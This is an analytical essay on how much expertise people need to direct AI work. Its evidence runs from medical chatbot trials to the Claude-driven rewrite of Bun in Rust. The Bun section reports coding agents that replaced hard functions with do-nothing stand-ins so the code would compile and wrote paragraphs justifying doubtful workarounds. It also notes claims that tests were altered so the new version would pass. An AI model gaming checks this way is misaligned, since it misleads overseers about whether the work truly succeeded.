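The models' score of 94.9% depends on an unusually good specification. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed that a trained professional would find the right level of care unambiguous. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so the models had to work out what mattered, but the doctors had put every fact the models needed into a single message. The score therefore measures how well models do with a history prepared by doctors, which no real patient has at the start.

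This objection bears more on the size of the gap than on whether it exists. The participants all had the same text, which included the facts that the doctors had selected. A real patient has to notice her symptoms before she can report them, and may not realize which ones are related. In that respect, the trial made specification easier than it is in real life.

The trial's use of made-up scenarios may have made specification harder in other respects. Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford University, points out in The Star that people may talk about such scenarios differently from their own health. Participants earned £2.25 for taking part, whereas someone in real pain has a better reason to describe it fully. She can also answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts when she presses on a particular spot. But she may be frightened, a factor the trial deliberately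 left out.

Studies suggest that people with real health questions also leave out context. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed HealthChat-11K, a collection of real health conversations with chatbots, and found that users may do this unintentionally and get misleading answers as a result. The omissions in the Oxford study were therefore probably not just a product of its made-up scenarios. But the analysis doesn't show how often an omission leads to a wrong decision, because researchers studying such conversations don't usually know what was wrong with the patient.

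The way information arrives may also matter. Mahdi says that people tend to give it gradually rather than all at once. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models do much worse when they receive the same information over several messages than all at the start. A model that asks good questions could therefore still lose some of the benefit if it doesn't keep track of the answers well.

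### Newer models and chatbots that ask

The three models in the Oxford trial are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times (republished in The Star) that the company's current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Both claims rest on the company's own data, and a sixfold increase from a very low rate could still leave most questions unasked. But the general practitioner in Business Standard says studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain when the models advise patients on where to seek care.

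Some tests of newer models use simulated patients, so they are weak evidence on this point. *MedPI* (2026) found that GPT-5 did comparatively well on core medical competence but fell far short of what safe use would require, and that OpenAI's models were the worst at managing questions. UNSW (2025) describes another study, in which the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot correctly diagnosed 77.3% of simulated cases of asthma and unstable angina but recommended unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of consultations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were also accurate but followed clinical checklists poorly. A patient who knows little medicine cannot easily tell that a test is unnecessary.

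The Oxford researchers also repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios. So a model that does well with simulated patients may still do badly with real ones.

Sayres and colleagues, at Google, tested whether people would accept being asked more questions. They had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary one and one trained to ask for missing context. Participants found the version that asked questions more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, people had valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several messages. But the researchers measured satisfaction, not whether anyone reached the right conclusion. People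 can be satisfied without reaching it, as the Oxford participants who would recommend GPT-4o show.

The best evidence that a chatbot can draw out the relevant facts by asking questions comes from a clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients talked to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no additional medical training, but its instructions set out the stages of a consultation. It kept a list of possible diagnoses and missing information, which it used to choose its questions. Before giving its assessment, it summarised the information it had gathered and invited the patient to correct the summary.

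Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's records. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%. Clinicians compared AMIE's lists of diagnoses with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which, and rated them about equally good. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective.

These patients had real symptoms and no scenario to copy from, so the result partly answers the objection about expert-written cases. It isn't directly comparable with the 69% in Oxford, where a model could score by mentioning any of several plausible conditions. The doctors in Boston also read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, which may have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers later treated as correct. The study cannot show how much the questions contributed, because no group of patients used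 a chatbot that asked fewer of them.

The AMIE study also did not test much of what went wrong in Oxford. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so someone with the student's headache should never have reached AMIE. Patients did not have to choose among the suggestions or decide where to seek care, because they already had an appointment with a doctor. Unlike someone using a chatbot at home, they also had another doctor who watched every conversation, ready to stop it if it became dangerous, and talked to them afterwards to correct any mistakes. None of these doctors had to stop a conversation, but they corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations with the 98 patients, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

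A trial in China comes closer to repeating the Oxford comparison with newer models. Its recruitment target was 6,360 people, and it finished in July 2025, according to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025). Participants read one of 48 short cases, guessed what was wrong and how urgent it was, then guessed again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The entry gives no results. The two guesses should let the researchers measure how often people corrected a wrong first guess after using DeepSeek and how often they abandoned a right one.

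## People directing AI outside their own field

The participants in the Oxford trial knew little medicine, while the engineers in the Buildrix pilot knew their own projects thoroughly. Much of the work given to AI comes from people between these extremes, such as an accountant who wants a script or a marketing manager who wants an article. They know a good deal about the task but couldn't do it well alone. If a good specification takes near-expertise, such people should gain little from AI until they know almost as much as a specialist.

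In interviews for *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), researchers who worked across two fields said AI helped them most in the field they knew less well. While 80% were highly confident in their main field, only 27% were in their second. One researcher learned little that was new from AI about operations management, her main field, but said it was "also educating me" in labour economics. Another used it to find out which concepts existed in an unfamiliar branch of computer science, and could then search for them. AI therefore seems to make it easy to get some idea of what is possible, which is one thing people need when they delegate a task. But these researchers were describing how much help they felt they got, and someone new to a field can't easily tell whether the help was any good.

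### Marketers and technologists writing for a website

At IG, a British online trading company, web analysts write articles about investing for the company's website. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI would let other IG employees do this equally well. They compared 12 web analysts with 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists. The marketers worked in the analysts' department and knew roughly what the job involved, but had never written such articles. The technologists were software developers and data scientists with no background in marketing or writing.

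Everyone first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI tool made for IG. IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5, according to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026). Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, says the researchers evaluated the articles for clarity and competence, using a scoring chart from IG's head of research. The average grades were as follows.

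| | Web analysts | Marketers | Technologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Plan with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.38 or 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and even the technologists' plans were better than those the analysts made without it. In writing, the marketers matched the analysts, but the technologists fell about half a point short. Harvard Business Review reports the technologists' writing grades as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand gives 3.42 as the grade with AI. If Harvard Business Review's figures are right, AI did not improve the quality of the technologists' writing.

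AI did save time. Across all participants, planning took 23 minutes with AI and 63 without, and writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap between specialists and outsiders the "GenAI wall". The wall limits quality, but delegation could still have helped the technologists. If they saved as much time as everyone else, they took a quarter of the time to write an article about as good as their unaided work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether IG can use an article that scores 3.4.

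The researchers attribute the wall to "knowledge distance", meaning how far a person's occupation is from the task. In their account, a plan follows a template, and a newcomer can tell whether the suggested headings and keywords make sense, but writing the article requires many small judgements about tone, emphasis and what will appeal to readers. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by one of the experiment's researchers, describes how these judgements went wrong. Marketers and analysts saw an article as a way to attract readers and turn them into customers, while the technologists treated it like technical documentation, which should be short and direct. When the technologists edited the AI's draft, they cut marketing language, removed the invitations to readers to take the next step and made the article too short to do well in search engines. One data scientist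 admitted he had "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'".

Olga Pirog, who used to lead IG's work on data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers "knew what good content looked like" but had no practice in writing it. The AI supplied the method they lacked. It could do the same for the technologists, but they also didn't know how to judge the result, and the AI couldn't give them that. Pirog now thinks companies should train people in what makes writing good and worry less about teaching them to write.

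It is less clear how the marketers used their knowledge. Harvard Business Review says that many technologists pasted in the AI's text, whereas Candelon and Bojinov emphasise edits that made it worse. Bojinov told Charter, a workplace publication, that people outside their field are "just performing at the baseline of the model". If the AI's draft would have earned 3.4 unedited, the marketers improved it by half a point because they knew what to change. If it would have earned 3.9, the marketers added nothing and the technologists made it worse, so the only knowledge needed was to leave the draft alone. Grading unedited AI drafts would distinguish these possibilities.

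The technologists' mistakes also look easy to prevent. An analyst could have told them in a few sentences to keep the invitations to readers and stay above a certain length. That may not have been enough, since nobody can write down every judgement about tone. A third group of technologists, given a page of advice, would have shown how much of the wall consists of things an expert can explain briefly.

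The marketers' success is also weaker evidence against the need for near-expertise than it seems. They worked beside the analysts and shared their vocabulary and their idea of what an article was for, so they may already have had most of an analyst's knowledge. If so, near-experts succeeded and people who knew almost nothing about the subject did not, but the experiment didn't test anyone in between.

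With only 12 analysts, the comparison between analysts and marketers is uncertain. If half of each group used AI, the grades for articles written with it come from about six analysts, 13 marketers and 20 technologists. If individual grades typically differ from their group's average by 0.7 points, which is my guess, the difference between analysts and marketers would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The analysts could then be considerably better than the marketers without the experiment detecting it. The half-point gap between marketers and technologists would be barely large enough to rule out chance. Charter points out that the tasks covered only a small part of marketing. The experiment also dates from 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves.

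### 400,000 sessions with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people and grades their expertise more finely. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gives about four instructions. After each one, the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, then reports back.

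Anthropic's researchers had a Claude model read each transcript, instead of reading it themselves, and answer questions about it, including who had made the decisions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which specified things such as what to do and what would count as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and the agent made the rest.

The model also rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. This rating concerns the subject of the task, which may have little to do with programming. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules her script must enforce and catches the case it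 gets wrong at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner.

A session counted as a "verified success" if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as tests passing, the user saving the changes to the project's history, or the user explicitly confirming that the result was right. The researchers excluded the sessions that had no clear goal, about 8% of the total. They also adjusted the results to compare sessions of similar estimated value that matched in kind, subject, month and whether the user worked in software.

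| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

A session "hit trouble" if the transcript had clear evidence of a problem, such as a failed test or a frustrated user. Novices still reached a verified success in 4% of these sessions, and experts in 15%. Novices also gave up more often. In 19% of their troubled sessions, the attempt failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% at all other levels.

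Success rises steeply with expertise at first and then levels off. If intermediate users had the 28% rate of verified success and experts the 33%, then 13 of the 18 percentage points between novice and expert are gained by the intermediate level, halfway up the scale. For partial success, at least 14 of the 15 points are gained by then. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit and that deep specialisation adds only a little.

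This counts against the premise that a good specification takes near-expertise. If the curve is right, someone who learns enough to be competent can direct the agent almost as well as a specialist. However, the scale is in levels of expertise, not hours of learning, so we can't read a knowledge share *f* off the curve without knowing how long each level takes to reach. An accountant may have spent years becoming competent at month-end accounts. Mastery usually takes much longer than competence, so a low *f* is plausible, but nobody measured it here.

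Expert users also got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Much of this difference comes from who the experts are and the kinds of work they do. After adjusting for these factors, Anthropic found that each step up the scale went with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% more from novice to expert, compared with 140% before adjustment. More actions aren't always a sign of good direction, since the agent took the most actions per prompt, about 16, when it made most of the planning decisions itself.

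The results by occupation are better evidence on whether the person delegating needs to know how the work is done. People in software jobs had verified successes in 34% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. All ten of the largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group. If people outside software tend to know less about programming, that lack of knowledge lowered their success rate by about five points, while being a novice in the subject lowered it by at least 13. A shop owner who wants a stock-control program would then gain more from working out how her stock moves than from taking a programming course.

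This comparison is less reliable than the one by expertise because the groups may not have attempted equally difficult tasks. A lawyer who wants to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts needs a simpler program than most software companies do. The lawyers and doctors who chose to use a programming agent may also have been unusually good with computers. The model could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

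The managers' results show how much the definition of success can matter. Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any group, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that skill at managing people may carry over to agents, but adds that managers may simply be more likely to say when they get what they asked for, which counts as hard evidence. Info Data's *L'AI scrive il codice, ma l'esperto decide la direzione* (2026), an Italian report on the same study, gives results on a looser measure that support the second explanation. On that measure, software workers succeeded in 60% of cases, people in legal jobs in 57%, people in health care in 56% and managers in 55%. If that measure is the model's judgement of success without the requirement for hard evidence, managers succeeded slightly less often than the other three groups but left more proof when they did.

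### What could bend the curve

The rating of expertise has a similar weakness. Users who gave precise directions were rated higher, so the "experts" are partly people who specify well. Their sessions succeed more often, which supports the idea that good specifications help but doesn't show how much someone has to know to write one. The rating might be too high for a novice who pasted in a colleague's careful instructions, or too low for a hurried specialist who typed "fix the chart".

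The same habits can also raise both the expertise rating and the measured success. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert and is more likely to end up with a passing test in the transcript. Info Data reports that novices succeeded 39% of the time and experts 65% by the looser measure. Dividing the verified success rates by these figures shows that about 38% of novices' successes and 51% of experts' left hard evidence. If novices' successes had left evidence as often as experts' did, their verified success rate would have been about 20% instead of 15%. That would remove roughly a quarter of the gap between the two groups, leaving the rest to some other cause, although the calculation is crude because the two sets of figures may not have had the same adjustments.

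One possible cause is that the model saw how each session turned out before it rated the user. When work goes smoothly, the person directing it looks competent. The researchers could check for this by rating users from their first message alone.

These problems may make novices look worse than they are, but others may hide how much mastery adds. If the model often confuses competent users with experts, the two groups will be mixed, and their success rates will look similar even if real experts do much better. Anthropic says that its ratings agree with a stronger model's in most sessions, but many could still be wrong. It also considers the sessions too long and complex for human ratings to settle how accurate the model's are.

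Experts probably also choose harder tasks. Among sessions that ran into problems, the average estimated value of the task roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. The adjustments for task value use the price of similar work on a freelance marketplace, which is a coarse measure of difficulty. If an expert and an intermediate user succeeded equally often, the curve would show them as equals even if the expert was getting more out of the agent by doing harder work.

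A more serious problem is that nobody saw what happened to the work afterwards. Suppose a novice asks for a sales forecast, receives one with a basic error and thanks the agent for a perfect result. The thanks count as hard evidence of success, while an expert's complaint about the same error would count as evidence of failure. These data therefore don't reveal failures that pass the user's check (*u* in the cost model), which are the failures expertise should help most to prevent.

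Most of these problems make the early part of the curve too steep or the later part too flat, so the true relationship could be closer to a straight line. The finding that novices do worst is more secure, since it holds on every measure and agrees with the experiment at IG. But the claim that mastery adds little depends on a model's ability to tell good users from excellent ones, and on successes that nobody followed up.

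These results are also hard for anyone outside the company to check. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a few labs hold most of the data on how people use AI, and that the analyses they publish often address their own questions. The company has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of its data. Such a group could repeat the expertise analysis with another company's model as the judge.

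### Twenty professionals and a missing label

To find out which failures users miss, researchers have to give everyone the same task and examine the results. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, did this with 20 professionals at a large technology company. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes and a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to complete an exercise that a company had used to hire data scientists.

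The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data, as the instructions stated, didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving. The agent tended to do this badly. For example, it might label people as likely to leave if they worked long hours and attended few meetings, then predict that label from their hours and meetings. The prediction is circular, so it will look more than 90% accurate while providing no information about who leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage.

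The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-reported experience and confidence in data science. Two members of the team graded each participant's notebook (a document that combines code, results and explanation) for completeness and valid reasoning. In interviews after the task, the researchers tested whether participants understood what they had made.

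| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity of the notebook | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding of the work | 51% | 22% |
| Circular label, among those who built a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average than experts' but slightly less valid, apparently because the two groups worked differently. Experts more often explored the data first, divided the task into steps and told the agent which method to use. The four participants who gave the agent critical guidance when reviewing its work were all experts. Novices more often pasted in the instructions and let the agent define the problem. One novice said he would have given the agent much more input if he had known enough to have an opinion.

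In the Claude Code sessions, users made most of the planning decisions. Here the most important planning decision was what should count as leaving, and many novices left it to the AI without realising. A senior designer sent only two prompts, one giving the task and asking for a plan, and the other asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. His notebook was 100% complete, but he could not explain how the model worked or say that the data lacked the information the model was supposed to predict. An AI model reading the transcript might well have classified the session as a success.

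He had the agent check its own work, and a software engineer had several agents criticise one another, but both of their completed notebooks still contained the circular label. Participants who were more willing to trust AI beforehand were much more confident in their results afterwards, but their notebooks were no better.

Expertise offered limited protection against mistakes. Eleven people submitted a circular model without noticing, and four of them were experts. The rates were four in six for experts and seven in nine for non-experts, a difference of less than one person. Expertise also helps only if the person directing the AI spends time using it. Three of the eight experts left most of the work to the agent and understood nothing about the result. One of them divided the task between three subagents and ran out of time before he could review their output.

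Participants had only 30 minutes for an exercise that job applicants had several days to do, so that time left them much less for finishing it. The four experts who gave critical guidance finished only 16% of the task on average. One of them, a data scientist, understood his work perfectly but completed an eighth of the task. With a longer deadline, the careful participants might have produced notebooks that were both complete and valid. The novices might also have learned more, though one who spent the whole session asking the agent good questions could not recall the answers afterwards. Delegating everything is also a poor way to learn. In the trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), developers understood less when they used AI to do the work than when they asked it for explanations.

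Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses, since they come from 20 people at one company doing one task. They also split participants into only two groups, so they can't say whether competence is nearly as good as mastery. Three of the eight "experts" were product managers or software engineers with good knowledge of data science, yet the only two people who recognised or deliberately avoided the circular label were data scientists. This hints that competence is not nearly as good, but two people are too few to establish it. Missing the circular label is the kind of failure that the Claude Code study could not detect.

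Participants also reviewed another flawed analysis without AI, and their results suggest why such failures are hard to catch. More than half noticed most of the mistakes that were plain from the text. Almost nobody found mistakes that required comparing a claim with the evidence for it. For example, all 20 participants missed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the actual correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero.

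How much someone needs to know to delegate a task may therefore depend on which failures are likely. A newcomer can see that an article plan has no headings, but only someone who knows why an article should include an invitation to readers will notice that it's missing. Similarly, a circular model looks better than a sound one until someone checks where its label came from.

A novice could ask that one-sentence question if an expert had told her to. The researchers graded every notebook against a fixed list of criteria, including whether the predictive model avoided the circular label. They first had an AI model apply the list, then checked its 160 scores and corrected 15. Most corrections concerned the validity of the predictive model, where the AI had sometimes missed the circular label even though the criteria covered it.

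## Rewriting the Bun software with an existing test suite

Software teams have long turned their experts' criteria into tests, which are short programs that run a larger program and check its behaviour. Even people who couldn't have written the tests can run them, so a good collection of tests (a test suite) is an oracle, a way to judge results without the principal's own expertise. In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner relied on a test suite when he had AI rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript applications.

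According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers must release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if they release it too early, the program may crash. Bun had many such bugs. Another language, Rust, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) rejects much of the code that would misuse memory. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need a year to rewrite Bun in Rust by hand, with no time for other improvements, but one engineer supervising a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days.

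Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that makes the model, and most of the figures are his own.

### The old program, its tests and a translation guide

Sumner didn't have to describe what Bun should do, because the old program already did it. He asked for a translation that kept the same structure and behaviour, so an agent that was unsure of a detail could look it up in the Zig code. The tests are in TypeScript and use Bun from the outside, as its users do, so they could check the Rust version just as well as the Zig one. On one Linux system, the suite made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests.

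Sumner still had to work out how to express Zig in Rust. He discussed it with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a translation guide. One rule that Gergely reproduces in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* bans several ready-made Rust libraries for files and network connections, because Bun handles those itself. Agents then wrote a second document specifying how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory.

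These rules are method knowledge, which the engineers in the Buildrix pilot could mostly leave out. For Bun, the method was part of the goal because the team had to maintain the new code and wanted it to look familiar.

### How the agents worked and what went wrong

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to agents in a loop. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first agent's reasoning, and they were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that code the compiler had accepted would make Bun release memory while another component was still using it.

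Up to 64 agents worked at once. When they had translated all the code, none of it worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents used these errors as their list of things to fix, then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a copy of the code began to undo one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to make every part compile, they replaced difficult functions with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments defending doubtful workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He generally corrected the instructions in the workflow rather than the code.

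The whole suite passed on all six platforms before Sumner adopted the new version, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* mentions critics who say that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, and changing a test can be legitimate. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error message. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. Changing that test would be sensible, but only someone who understands the test would know that.

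### Who paid for the knowledge

Specifying how Bun should behave in 60,000 situations takes a great deal of expertise, so in a sense Bun fits the premise that a good specification takes near-expertise. But people with that expertise had already written the specification down as tests, which a computer can run even if nobody remembers why each one exists. In the cost model, whoever inherits the tests needs a much smaller knowledge share *f*. They can specify the work just by asking for every test to pass, and checking it takes mostly computer time, at least for the behaviour the tests cover.

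Bun's developers wrote most of the tests over the previous five years to avoid breaking their own program. The developers of Node.js, the older program Bun aims to replace, unintentionally contributed others. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that they had added 1,517 tests from Node's suite to the ones Bun must pass after every change. Bun passes 403 of Node's 415 tests for one of its main web components, but only 22 of 110 for a debugging tool. In October, Sumner (2026) announced in *Bun v1.4.3* a tool that finds certain errors in TypeScript code. It is also a translation of an existing program, and it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. A mature product with public tests has become much easier to imitate, but the first maker of a new kind of product still has to work out and write down what it should do.

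The AI's work on Bun would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, though the company paid less. Gergely compares this sum to one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company. By that comparison, it is about a third of the salary cost of the rewrite by hand that Sumner had estimated. The $165,000 excludes Sumner's own time and the work still to come. A programmer in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objects that an ordinary rewrite would have produced idiomatic Rust, whereas Bun's new code still needs expensive reworking to become idiomatic. Sumner says the team would never have spent a year on a rewrite and would have kept fixing the same kinds of bugs.

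### Could someone who knew neither language have run the project?

Such a person could have asked Claude to make the tests pass and seen whether they did. Several of Sumner's interventions, such as stopping agents from undoing one another's work or dealing with a full disk, required no knowledge of Zig or Rust.

Others did require expertise. Sumner decided to translate everything at once because he had once translated a program by hand and found that this worked better than replacing it gradually. He compared much of the Rust code with the Zig code himself and confirmed that the tests were really running. Gergely thinks only a Rust expert could make sense of the translation guide, and says anyone repeating the project would need, among other things, an engineer who knows the program very well. When Sumner adopted the Rust version, he also advertised for maintainers with more than five years'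 experience of Rust and C or C++, according to OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*.

Some people doubt Sumner's own expertise. Kelley (2026), in an essay also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, recalls that when Sumner took up Zig, he took on problems he could not yet solve. Kelley is hardly neutral, since he created Zig and Bun had just abandoned it. But if he is right, the project depended more on knowing Bun than on mastering Zig.

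An outsider might still have managed the rewrite. The tests would have caught any function they used that was only an empty stand-in, and Claude might have written a passable guide without Sumner's help. The program would most likely have passed the tests after more false starts and at greater expense, but it might have been hard to maintain or insecure, and the outsider would have had no way to tell. Nobody has tried this, although giving the same tests and budget to someone who can't program would be a fairly simple experiment.

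### A C compiler built against another compiler

An Anthropic project from early 2026 had tests but no old program to translate. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access wrote a C compiler. He specified some of the design and left the rest to the agents.

| | Bun | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| New code | about 1,009,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
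| Time | 11 days | 2 weeks |
| Agents at once | up to 64 | 16 |
| Cost at public prices | $165,000 | just under $20,000 |
| Tests passed at the end | all | 99% in most suites |

The new compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, along with many other programs. But it used GCC, an established compiler, for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that step exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which do the last stages of the work, still had bugs. It couldn't build every project, and even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these defects, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

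The "almost" in the headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, because Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' tests and environment. He found good existing test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He says the tests have to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. Existing test suites therefore supplied much of the knowledge, but it took an expert to decide where they fell short. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the result. One point Willison (2026) took from the review is that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code.

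Carlini also had to divide the work among the agents. While many tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But building Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. He then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If Linux didn't work, the agent could hand some of the new compiler's files back to GCC until it found the ones the new compiler had miscompiled. Agents could then work on different files, although some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler compiled both.

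### Dividing a goal into parts

Carlini used GCC to divide a task that had no obvious parts. Designers can also make a program modular from the start, just as modular design lets Boeing buy engines it can't make itself. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, explains how with the example of a program that indexes lines of text. The program lists each line once for every word in it, rotated so that word comes first, and sorts the results alphabetically. "War and Peace" also appears as "and Peace War" and "Peace War and".

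Parnas thought most programmers would make each step a separate part of the program, with one reading the lines, the next rotating them, and others sorting and printing them. But then every part depends on exactly how the computer stores the lines, and anyone who changes the storage must change every part. Parnas instead had a single part handle storage. The other parts use it to get, say, the third letter of the second word in line seven, whatever that letter's location, so a change to the storage affects only the part that handles it.

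Each part in his design hides a decision from the rest behind an interface, which defines the requests other parts can make and the answers they should get. The interface should reveal as little as possible about how the part works. Someone delegating the work doesn't need to know what the interface hides.

Suppose an archivist wants a program to compress scanned maps. She can write the interface on a page. The program must turn each map into a smaller file and turn that file back into the exact original. It must shrink a sample of 1,000 maps to no more than 40% of their total original size, and it must report an error if a file is damaged. Writing such a program could take an engineer months of work on the statistics of map images. The archivist needs almost none of that knowledge to specify the program, or to test it in an afternoon by having a computer compare every restored map with the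 original.

Suppose she also wants each map to appear on a reader's screen within one second of a click. An uncompressed map takes a second to download. The engineer could compress the maps to 40% of their size, or to 60% with a simpler method that is faster to decompress.

| | Compressed to 40% | Compressed to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading | 0.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Restoring the map | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
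| Everything else | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |

The program that meets her specification makes the website too slow, while one that violates the specification would be fast enough. To write the right specification, she would have to know how long restoring a map takes and how fast her readers' connections are, which the interface was supposed to spare her. Parnas's own design could also run much more slowly than the conventional one, because its parts kept calling one another. His remedy was a tool that would merge them in the finished program. The archivist can still measure the total time with a stopwatch, even if she can't tell which part to change.

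Security is harder to test than speed because it can't be measured as directly. Suppose one part of the website accepts maps from volunteers under any file name, and another saves each file under the name it receives. Both parts do what their interfaces require, but together they may let a stranger replace one of the website's own programs by uploading a file with the same name. The archivist won't test for this unless she knows it can happen, which requires understanding how the parts interact. Bun's security problems were also spread across several parts. In the week of the merge, its developers fixed 36 of them, in components from the package installer to the database connections, according to a changelog titled *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). Some of these problems may not have come from the rewrite.

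Memory bugs also involve more than one part of a program, because releasing a piece of memory is safe only if no other part still needs it. Rust's compiler can check this automatically in most of a program, which makes it an oracle for a requirement that no single interface could capture. It can't fully do so in code marked "unsafe", where programmers switch off some of the checks. Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Bun has so much unsafe code that the rewrite didn't deliver the memory safety it was meant to provide. Sumner says about 4% of the Rust code is unsafe, much of it in single lines that connect Bun to components in other languages.

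### Behaviour that no test covers

The rewrite from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left in a provisional limit that cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently no test did. Another fault arose because a certain kind of internal check always runs the code inside it in Zig, but the compiler removes the Rust equivalent, including that code, from the version users install. One such check contained a step that keeps a web page up to date while a developer edits it, so that feature sometimes broke for users, though it worked in the team's test versions.

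In the cost model, these are bad results that pass the check (*u*). A test suite reduces them only in behavior that someone thought to test, and a perfect score doesn't show how many faults remain. The old program helped because the team could compare the two versions on any behavior, tested or not.

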